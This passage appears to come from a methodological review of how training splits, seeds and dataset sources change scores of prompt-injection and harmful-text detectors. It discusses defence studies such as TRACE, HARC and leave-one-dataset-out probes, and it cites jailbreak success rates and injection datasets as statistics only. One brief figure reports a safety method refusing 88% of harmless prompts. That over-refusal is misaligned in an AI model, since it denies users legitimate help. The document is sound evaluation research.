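The binomial formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the ID spread comes from the changing test prompts. RoBERTa's mean ID accuracy was 0.964 on 149 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 0.015. The reported standard deviation was 0.028. Variances add, so the test prompts' share is the ratio of the squared values, 0.00023 out of 0.00078, or about 30%. This leaves a standard deviation of about 0.024 for retraining and threshold choice. The test prompts' share could be closer to 25%, because test sets drawn from one pool of 992 prompts differ a little less than sets drawn from an unlimited source.

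The same calculation gives 37% for TF-IDF, 54% for plain BGE and 59% for DeBERTa. It fails for BGE + IBVS because test items alone should produce an SD of about 0.028 at that detector's accuracy of 0.868, but the reported SD is only 0.010, which would leave no variance to attribute to retraining. An SD from three runs can easily be too low or too high by chance, so RoBERTa's 30% is also only a rough indication.

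On the frozen regimes, item error, which comes from the finite number of prompts, affects the regime means instead of the split SDs. With accuracy in place of macro-F1, the binomial formula gives an estimate of about 5% for item error's share of the variance between RoBERTa's three regime means. Larger test sets would therefore do little to bring those means closer together.

### Comparing detectors with generalizability theory

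The model so far describes one detector at a time. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, extends it to comparisons between detectors. The objects of measurement are whatever researchers want to tell apart, usually students but here detectors. The conditions that vary, such as the split and the regime, are called facets. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict how precise another design would be.

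Whether a comparison will hold up depends on the interactions that involve the object. A regime that lowers every detector's score by 0.10 leaves the ranking intact, whereas a regime that hurts only some detectors changes it. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* sets out the standard formulas with patients as the object. For detectors, they become:

relative error = (detector × regime)/R + (detector × split)/S + (detector × split × regime and residual)/(SR)

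generalizability coefficient = detector variance / (detector variance + relative error)

The coefficient runs from 0, where the ranking is pure noise, to 1. A second coefficient, Φ, also counts the effects that affect all detectors equally. It applies when the question is whether a detector meets a fixed standard, such as catching 90% of attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda's figures allow a rough estimate of the detector component for their four basic detectors, without rules or hybrids. Averaged over the three regimes, macro-F1 was 0.659 for TF-IDF, 0.675 for RoBERTa, 0.682 for BGE and 0.707 for DeBERTa, an SD of 0.020. If the four were equally good in general and differed only in which regimes suited them, we would expect their averages to have an SD of about 0.062. Because the observed SD is smaller, the estimated detector component is zero, and so is the generalizability coefficient. This quantifies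 Akinrele and Gowda's conclusion that no detector is best in general, although the estimate is very uncertain with only four detectors and three regimes.

The interaction between detector and regime accounts for 93% of the variation in this table of twelve means. The regimes hardly differ in average difficulty: their means over the four detectors are 0.678, 0.698 and 0.667, with the hard-negative regime the easiest by this measure. RoBERTa's regime component therefore mostly reflects how well RoBERTa suits each regime, and TF-IDF's component reflects that TF-IDF suits the regimes very differently. Noise from the splits can explain only about 4% of the interaction, so more splits would not make the ranking more general.

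*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a similar pattern for language models. It covers five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software through which a model receives its tasks). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, and the generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The decision study predicted that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to only 0.51. The interval is so wide that the ranking could be useless or good, so the paper advises against basing deployment decisions on a single combined safety score.

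Small tables also make it hard to tell a real interaction from noise. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) addresses this by simulating data with the same numbers of models, instruments and repeats as the real study, but giving each model one fixed set of preferences that all the instruments measure. It then runs the same analysis on the simulated data to see how much interaction the analysis reports when none exists. A study with three splits could use this method to set a noise floor for its split-by-regime interaction.

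Another mistake is to ignore the crossing. RoBERTa has nine scores on the frozen regimes, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.022 for their average. The crossed formula, with the regimes treated as random, gives 0.036 to 0.044, because the nine scores come from only three splits and three regimes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) documents the effect for probes, which read a property of a language model from its internal activity. The study used 36 prompt wrappers (the text placed around each test item), formed by combining two sets of six. Treating them as 36 separate draws gave a coefficient of 0.63, while the crossed analysis gave 0.26.

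### Mixed-effects models

The subtraction method needs a complete table with equal numbers of runs. Linear mixed-effects models estimate the same components without that restriction. They use fixed effects for particular conditions whose averages are of interest, and random effects for conditions that represent a larger population and whose variance is of interest. These models are often fitted by restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the variances that best explain the data, allowing for the averages being estimates too. Messing uses this method through lme4, a widely used software package.

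For a detector study, a mixed-effects model could treat the regime as a fixed effect, and the split, split-by-regime interaction and test prompt as random effects. If fitted to the results for each prompt, the model could estimate test-item error directly, without the binomial formula. It could also handle missing results from a failed training run.

In machine learning, *DECoVaC* (2019) applied these models to variation from random seeds and from reruns with other training settings. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, gave a fuller method and tested it on a published technique for training a text summariser. They trained the summariser 30 times, once for each combination of three strengths of a stabilising penalty, two kinds of noise and five random seeds, and scored every summary by its word overlap with a reference summary.

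The penalty strength accounted for 8% to 28% of the variance, depending on the version of the score, and the random seed accounted for less than 1%. The choice of settings could reverse the published result. The new technique beat the older baseline with the best settings, but over all 30 runs it averaged 41.1 points against the baseline's 44.2.

The seed's contribution, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible, is small relative to the total variance but large relative to the improvement that the technique's inventors had reported. On the main score, the seed accounts for 0.7% of the total variance, which includes differences between individual summaries with an SD of nearly 10 points. That 0.7% corresponds to an SD of about 1.1 points, while the reported improvement on the same score was 0.2 points. Averaging over thousands of summaries removes most of the variation between summaries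 but not the seed effect, which is common to all of them.

### Brittlebench and the choice of denominator

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divide variance into just two parts, the difficulty of the test items and the wording of the prompt. They altered questions from existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example by paraphrasing or by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. They then recorded whether each of eight language models answered each version correctly.

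The item part is the variance of the success rate from one question to another. The prompt part is the average variance within a question. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and answers a second correctly in half of its wordings. The success rates, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625 around their mean of 0.75. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.25, for an average of 0.125. Prompt wording accounts for 0.125 of the total variance of 0.1875, or two thirds. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

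It was around half for most of the open-weight models (those with publicly available weights) and above a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt part was larger than the item part for the MMLU benchmark and for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The prompt part combines any effect that a wording has on all questions, the interaction between wording and question, and the residual. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so a model that answers partly at random would look sensitive to wording even if it were not. They therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound. RoBERTa's pooled split SD has the same limitation, since it also combines an effect with its interaction and residual.

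On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to wording, while Messing attributes less than 3% to it. These percentages have different denominators, because Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single answers, while Messing divides the variance of an average over 200 questions and four wordings. Adding questions or wordings to that average reduces the variance from the interaction between them, but only adding questions reduces the variance from question difficulty. Messing also used cleaner wordings and eight repeats, so less random variation was counted as an effect of wording. A percentage of variance attributed to the training split would be just as hard to interpret without knowing whether the total is for single prompts, single runs or averages.

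### Where to spend the next run

For a fixed number of training runs, the average is more precise when each run uses a new split. Under the variance formula, 12 splits with one training seed each give a split term of σ²ₛ/12, while six splits with two seeds each give σ²ₛ/6. The seed term is σ²ₜ/12 in both cases. However, some splits need more than one seed so that the seed component can be estimated. Messing found a similar effect of repetition on MMLU, where asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on new questions and wordings.

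Adding splits or seeds does not reduce the regime term, σ²ᵣ/R. If all of RoBERTa's within-regime variance comes from the split, the variance of the average is 0.00183/3 + 0.00392/3 with three splits and 0.00183/30 + 0.00392/3 with thirty, so the standard error falls from 0.044 to 0.037. The ranges in the table run from this case to the one in which all the within-regime variance is interaction and residual.

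| Design | RoBERTa standard error | TF-IDF standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 splits, 3 regimes | 0.036–0.044 | 0.090–0.094 |
| 30 splits, 3 regimes | 0.034–0.037 | 0.089–0.091 |
| Unlimited splits, 3 regimes | 0.033–0.036 | 0.089–0.090 |
| 3 splits, 6 regimes | 0.026–0.036 | 0.064–0.068 |

Using ten times as many training runs reduces RoBERTa's standard error by 7% to 16% and TF-IDF's by 1% to 3%. Adding three regimes reduces both standard errors more than adding 27 splits does, and it requires no training. These figures are based on treating the regimes as a random sample and assuming that new ones would vary as much as the current three.

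Anand derives the same kind of limit for benchmarks scored by a single judge model, where the interaction between system and judge caps reliability, however many test items are added. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, an unlimited number of items would raise the coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, while an unlimited number of prompt wrappers would raise it to 0.54.

Extra splits reduce the standard error much more when the claim concerns a fixed regime, because the regime term then drops out. For RoBERTa's mean macro-F1 on the hard-negative regime, going from three splits to thirty would reduce the standard error from 0.031 to 0.010.

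## How much does a score change when only the training data or the training seed changes?

Researchers who report results over "different seeds" may have run either of two experiments. Some redraw the split, so each run trains on different prompts. Others keep the training data fixed and change only the initial weights, the data order and other random steps. The ± value looks the same either way, but it measures training-seed variance alone only when the data is fixed. When the split is redrawn, it also includes the effect of the data.

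When the test data resemble the training data, a new training seed usually changes the score only a little, and much of that change is noise from the finite test set. On out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, changing only the training seed can move accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Several training seeds within each split

A nested design measures the effects of both the training data and the training seed. The team redraws the training split several times, trains on each split several times with different seeds, and scores every run on the same frozen test set. The scores below are invented TPRs at 5% FPR.

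| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Split B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Split C | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Within a row, only the training seed differs. The three row variances average 0.00057, which gives a training-seed SD of 0.024. The variance of the row means is 0.0021, which includes a third of the seed variance because each mean averages three runs. Subtracting that third leaves a split variance of 0.0019, or an SD of 0.044.

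Two teams could both accurately report "three seeds" but expect different SDs. A team that trained once on each of three splits would expect an SD of about 0.050 and could not tell how much of it came from the data. A team that trained three times on one split would expect about 0.024.

Redrawing the training split while keeping the seed fixed may not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights leads to as much disagreement between runs as ordinary retraining does. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the finding, although the result depended on how long training lasted. A new split changes far more than one bit, so training probably takes a different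 path even if the seed stays the same.

If these findings carry over to detectors, Akinrele and Gowda's spread includes training randomness whether or not they changed their encoders' training seed along with the split. But both studies behind the findings trained image classifiers from random weights, and a short fine-tuning run from a pretrained encoder may be less sensitive.

### Varying one source at a time

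In the standard comparison of data sampling with initialisation, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) used five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with the encoder BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed each time.

Data sampling produced the most variance. Initialisation generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. Across 20 independent searches for good training settings, the choice of settings added on average about as much variance as initialisation. The separate variances do not sum to the total because the sources are not independent.

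Bouthillier and colleagues changed the test items along with the training examples, so these results do not show that the choice of training examples matters more than initialisation. They drew each training set from the data with replacement (a bootstrap) and tested on the examples left out. On the three classification tasks, the binomial formula for test-item error gave a spread close to the full observed spread, and they attribute the data-sampling variance largely to the limited size of the test set. Their "data" variance is thus comparable to the spread on Akinrele and Gowda's ID test sets. On a fixed test set, the variance from the training split could be much smaller, perhaps even smaller than training-seed variance.

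Their other main result concerns the precision of an average. Ideally, a team would repeat everything for every run, including the search for training settings. It is much cheaper to search once and reuse the settings, but then all runs share whatever luck that search had. If v is the variance of one score and ρ the average correlation between runs, the mean of k runs has the variance:

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

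As the number of runs grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρv. The average can therefore never be more precise than an average of about 1/ρ independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, averaging a hundred runs gives about the same precision as averaging two independent ones.

Randomising more sources of variation lowers ρ, the correlation between runs. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initialisation, 100 runs gave an estimate at best as precise as one from two ideal runs. Changing only the data sample made 100 runs as precise as two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task, and changing everything except the training settings made them as precise as two to 100. A set of 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

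In a detector study, averaging over many training seeds on one split therefore averages out the effect of initialisation but not the effect of that particular split. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend redrawing the test set, which suits a study of average performance on one kind of data. A frozen test set is better for measuring the effect of a change in training.

### Equal ID scores and different OOD scores

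The best-known evidence that training runs can score similarly on an ID test but differently on other tests dates from 2019 and 2020. Part of it is still relevant because it concerns BERT, an encoder in the same family as the RoBERTa and DeBERTa detectors.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in data order and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI, the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

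They then tested all 100 versions on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another that contains all its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the versions, compared with 50% for guessing.

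The instability was confined to one of the six main categories in HANS. In the category where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best runs were hardly better than guessing. Results in the other five categories were fairly consistent.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that chance determines which one a run finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this view from Juneja and colleagues. They found that runs that handle the overlap examples better and runs that rely on the shortcut occupy separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

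The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with similar ID scores that behave differently elsewhere. This differs from an ordinary drop under new conditions, where identically trained models all learn the same wrong pattern from the data, so their mean score falls but the spread stays small.

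They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained classifier, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and how the new weights were initialised. The table gives the mean accuracy and SD in percent. ImageNet is the ID test, the next four rows use distorted versions of its images, and ObjectNet has photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

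| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

Scores varied more on every shifted test than on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ImageNet, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. A stable in-distribution score therefore does not guarantee a stable out-of-distribution score, though a shift in the data does not always make scores unstable.

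A run's ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted images, and its accuracy on one distortion did little to predict its accuracy on another. In the variance model, most of the seed effect was an interaction with the test set, so no seed was consistently good or bad across test sets. If training splits behave the same way, a detector's rank among versions retrained on other splits will not carry over from one attack regime to the next.

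D'Amour and colleagues also used a nested design, with pretraining in place of the split. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Accuracy at identifying whom a pronoun refers to stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models' reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied much more. They found evidence of underspecification in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Detector developers usually download one pretrained encoder, so their repeated runs don't capture the variance from pretraining.

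DeBERTa's detection rate on the hard-negative regime is unstable, much like BERT's performance on HANS. But Akinrele and Gowda also changed the training prompts, so this similarity does not establish that the training seed caused the instability.

### How much of the spread is noise from a finite test set?

Two trained versions of a detector can be equally good and still get different scores, because each makes mistakes on different borderline prompts. These differences would cancel out over an unlimited number of prompts, but they don't fully cancel out over a few hundred, even if the test set is fixed.

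Jordan, in a paper first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, found that nearly all the run-to-run variation in ordinary image classification comes from the particular choice of test images. He trained a small network 60,000 times on the CIFAR-10 image collection, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. He then split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

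The runs made their errors almost independently, so knowing that a run got one image wrong revealed hardly anything about the next. This gives a way to estimate how much the runs differ in true accuracy:

1. For each test item i, find the share of runs that get it wrong, εᵢ.
2. Add up εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all n items and divide by n². This is the variance that independent errors would produce.
3. Subtract it from the observed variance of the scores, and multiply by n/(n − 1).

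The observed SD on CIFAR-10 was 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if errors were independent. The remaining variance corresponds to an SD of 0.033 points in true accuracy. Repeatedly training a regularised linear model gave an SD below 0.01 points even before correction, which supports the assumption that initialisation hardly affects the logistic-regression detectors.

Jordan found two exceptions, both relevant to detectors. One is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the estimated SD in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. This SD can therefore differ tenfold between two encoders of the same type trained on the same task. Mosbach and colleagues, whom he cites, recommend warming up the learning rate and training for longer at a lower rate. Akinrele and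 Gowda used a warm-up but do not give the number of epochs, so it is unclear how far they followed the rest of this advice.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated an SD in true accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on the usual test set. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings instead of photographs, the SD was 0.257 points, enough that the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. He found similarly raised variance on two other shifted sets and could not explain the increase.

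His results are therefore compatible with those on underspecification. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues had similarly compared their models' scores with what randomly distributed errors would produce. The differences between ResNet-50 runs were consistent with chance on ImageNet (p = 0.203) but hard to attribute to chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

The same reasoning applies to RoBERTa's results on the frozen regimes. Akinrele and Gowda do not publish per-prompt errors, but independent errors cannot produce a variance above e(1 − e)/n, where e is the average error rate. The table compares that limit with the observed SD across the three splits. It treats macro-F1 as accuracy, which is roughly right because each regime has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts.

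| Regime | Prompts | Highest SD from independent errors | Observed SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | 768 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Hard-negative | 678 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| Standard injection | 3,986 | 0.008 | 0.042 |

With three runs and normally distributed scores, an excess as large as the one on the primary regime would occur by chance about one time in 20, and excesses as large as those on the other two regimes would each occur less than one time in 1,000. Most of RoBERTa's OOD spread on those two regimes therefore reflects real differences between the trained detectors. Some of these differences may come from the threshold, since moving it changes the labels of many prompts at once.

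### Fine-tuned language models in 2025 and 2026

The training seed still matters for much larger models, but the size of its effect varies widely between properties of the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports results from three training seeds for a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The share of the reasoning written in Greek stayed at 100%, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

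In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents try to improve the same smaller language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Most standard deviations (SDs) in scores across three training seeds were between one and three points. On coding tests, the SD for the final models was 1.7 points with Claude Code and 6.9 points with Codex.

Scores varied relatively little in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), which fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on random numbers instead of text as a baseline. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.3 to 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, although each run also drew new random inputs.

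The variation in the 35-billion-parameter Greek model shows that size alone does not make fine-tuning stable. Size did make a difference in pretraining, however. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions first converged and then drifted apart, and only the larger models' predictions converged again later in training.

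These results all concern general capability or next-word predictions. They show that seed variance persists in current models, but not how it changes when the test consists of attacks.

### TRACE: new splits and new seeds together

A closer case is TRACE (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard built to detect harmful text while a language model is writing it. A codebook, learned beforehand, sorts the model's internal activity at each word or word fragment into one of 800 recurring patterns. A small recurrent network then reads the activity and the patterns in order and updates a risk score.

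The main results use seed 42. The repeats use seeds 43 and 44, which changed both the detector's training-validation split and the randomness of training. The codebook and training settings stayed the same. Garg and colleagues describe the spread as detector variation with a fixed representation.

The table gives the F1 score for harmful responses when TRACE is allowed to flag harm at any point in the text. The rows are combinations of three language models and two datasets. Kelp is a competing detector.

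| Model and dataset | TRACE, seed 42 | TRACE, three seeds | Kelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, WildGuard | 0.837 | 0.836 ± 0.006 | 0.803 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.778 ± 0.029 | 0.693 |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 0.734 | 0.745 ± 0.015 | 0.735 |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 0.935 | 0.931 ± 0.011 | 0.896 |
| Llama, S-Eval | 0.961 | 0.955 ± 0.007 | 0.919 |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 0.918 | 0.925 ± 0.007 | 0.904 |

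The official test sets are the same for every seed, so the spread must come from training. It could be due to the new training examples, the new validation examples (which determine the checkpoint) or the training randomness. With only one run per split, the experiment cannot separate these.

F1 varied far more than ROC-AUC, whose SD never exceeded 0.004, even though the threshold was fixed in advance at 0.5 for every run. The detectors ranked responses almost equally well each time, but their risk scores shifted relative to the threshold, which changed F1.

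The repeats also show which comparisons depend on the seed. With seed 42, TRACE beats Kelp in five of the six settings and loses by a negligible 0.001 with InternLM on WildGuard. The published mean and SD imply that TRACE scored about 0.738 and 0.762 there with the other two seeds, so it would have won all six settings with either of them. With Llama on WildGuard, the least stable setting, the lowest of TRACE's three scores works out at about 0.745, still well above Kelp's 0.693.

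Reusing the codebook and settings leaves two sources of variation unmeasured. Measurements by Bouthillier and colleagues suggest that a new search for settings could add about as much variance as a new initialisation. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of the features learned from a model's internal activity overlap between seeds, even with identical data. Paulo and Belrose studied a different kind of feature, but a codebook may also vary between seeds.

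A new codebook would probably change TRACE's detection scores only slightly. When Garg and colleagues used the raw activity without the codebook's patterns, F1 on Qwen changed by at most 0.007. A new codebook could have a greater effect on two other functions of TRACE, which use the patterns to steer the model away from harmful text and to explain the detector's decisions.

### HARC: repeated runs for only one method

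In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the language model itself so that recognising a harmful request leads it to refuse. Their main comparison uses one seed per method. HARC and plain supervised fine-tuning used seed 0, and three other trained methods used seed 42, the default in their published code. They repeated HARC with three seeds and report low variance on all benchmarks, but they did not report repeats for the other methods.

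The repeats support the claim that HARC improves on the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2%, far more than a low seed variance could explain. The repeats all used the same training corpus, so they give little evidence about how the results would change with a different sample of training prompts.

Another seed is more likely to reverse a comparison between methods when the gap is small. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, had an average attack success rate of 12.0%, compared with 9.2% for HARC, and another seed might have put it ahead. RepBend had a lower rate than either, at 7.8%, but it refused 88% of the harmless prompts in one test, while HARC refused 3.5%. A new seed is very unlikely to close that gap in refusals.

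HARC's low variance cannot be used to estimate its competitors' variance, as the tenfold difference between the two versions of BERT shows. Repeating only one method's runs also adds little precision to a comparison. If both methods have the same seed SD, σ, the difference between one run of each has an SD of 1.41σ. Averaging three runs of one method lowers this to 1.15σ, and averaging three runs of both lowers it to 0.82σ.

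Matching the runs can make the comparison even more precise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured how much an extra training stage improved a model's descriptions of its own internal activity by comparing the same model before and after that stage for each of five seeds. The average gain on one score was 0.089, with an SD of only 0.010 across seeds. Runs of two unrelated training methods have little in common even when they share a seed number, but detectors can be matched by split because they all train on the same prompts.

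## How much does a score change when the test data come from another source?

Prompt-injection detectors often score almost perfectly on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but much worse on other datasets. In the broadest comparison so far, ROC-AUC fell by 8 to 17 points on unseen datasets, and accuracy on individual datasets fell by up to 25 points. The cause of such a drop is hard to identify because the attacks, benign prompts, prompt lengths and class balance usually all change with the source.

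### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing measures how well a detector handles an unfamiliar source. With K datasets, the procedure is:

1. Set one dataset aside and train a detector on all the others.
2. Run the detector on the dataset left out and record its risk scores.
3. Put the dataset back, and repeat with a new detector for each of the other datasets.
4. Compute a score for each dataset. For a pooled score, combine the risk scores from all K rounds as if one detector had produced them.

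In ordinary cross-validation, every part usually contains prompts from every dataset, so the detector has always trained on the sources it is tested on.

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* applied both methods to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and benign text. Two datasets share a password set-up, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds. The detectors are linear probes, which use logistic regression to classify a language model's internal activity at the end of the user's message.

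| Language model | Cross-validated AUC | LODO AUC | Reported gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B give a gap of 16.9, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. Both Qwen probes score slightly higher than the Llama probe under cross-validation but far lower under LODO.

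Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy with and without the source in the training data. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Dataset | Source in training | Source left out | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
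| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the smallest gaps may be noise. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The four large gaps are much too large to come from test-item error.

### Seventeen accuracies and one narrow interval

At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's LODO accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, which contains only attacks, to 99.6% on Dolly, which contains only ordinary, benign instructions. The HarmBench figure therefore measures how many attacks the probe caught (it missed 57%), and the Dolly figure measures how often it avoided false alarms (it raised them on 0.4% of prompts).

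Accuracy varies almost as much between datasets of the same class. Among the datasets made up entirely of attacks, it ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, where the attacks are instructions hidden in tool outputs. The probe caught 90.8% of the attacks in AdvBench, even though they are harmful requests, like most of those in HarmBench. On the benign datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on the Enron emails.

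Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC of 0.912 is only 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because it treats the 105,034 prompts as a random sample and the datasets as fixed. It therefore reflects how much the AUC would vary with other prompts from the same datasets, but not with other datasets.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty that the interval leaves out. The 17 values have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the standard error of the mean would be 16.4/√17, or 4.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from 72% to 89%. The binomial formula for 105,034 prompts gives a standard error of 0.12 points, about a thirtieth as large. The 4.0-point figure is approximate, since the datasets are not a random sample and the accuracies mix detection rates with false-alarm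 rates, but it is still a much better guide to performance on a new source.

Another weakness of the pooled AUC is that it compares risk scores from 17 different probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a score of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in every round. These shifts in scale could account for part of the 8.4-point gap, even where a probe ranks the prompts in its own test set well. AUC can be computed within a single dataset only for the six that contain both classes, where it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

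A source that is hard for one probe can be easy for another. The Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. Reading the same language model's activity a few tokens later raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, from 71.4% to 29.1%. The same kind of interaction between detector and regime dominated Akinrele and Gowda's results.

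### What changes when a dataset is left out

LODO changes the training set as well as the test set in every round, so it does not isolate the effect of the test environment. BIPIA, a large set of documents with injected instructions, supplies about 29% of all the attacks. When it is left out, about 39% of the remaining training prompts are malicious, compared with about 52% when Enron is left out. Fomin gave the malicious and benign classes equal weight in training, which offsets the change in balance but does not make up for the kinds of attack missing from the training set.

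LODO trains a separate detector for each left-out dataset and tests it only on that dataset. The 48-point difference between AdvBench and HarmBench therefore comes from two probes, one trained with HarmBench but not AdvBench and the other with AdvBench but not HarmBench, so some of the difference may be due to training. Environment variance can be measured by leaving out several datasets together, training one detector on the rest, and testing it on each left-out dataset, as in Akinrele and Gowda's frozen regimes.

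The gaps in the table of six datasets are easier to interpret because both columns test on the same source, and the training data differ in whether they include it. The 25.4-point gap on Jayavibhav therefore measures the benefit of training on that source rather than the difficulty of the test.

How unfamiliar a test dataset is also depends on which other datasets stay in the training data. Fomin repeated the experiment, leaving whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out, presumably because training on one had helped the probe classify the other. Accuracy on indirect injections, which are hidden in documents or tool outputs, hardly changed (62.3% to 61.6%).

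LODO also doesn't estimate split variance. The datasets determine the rounds, and the logistic regression reaches the same solution each time, so a rerun on the same prompts would return the same AUC of 0.912. Measuring it would require drawing several training samples from the remaining datasets in each round.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin suggests that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label it correctly without learning anything about attacks. Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap between cross-validation and LODO, which was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five mixed datasets.

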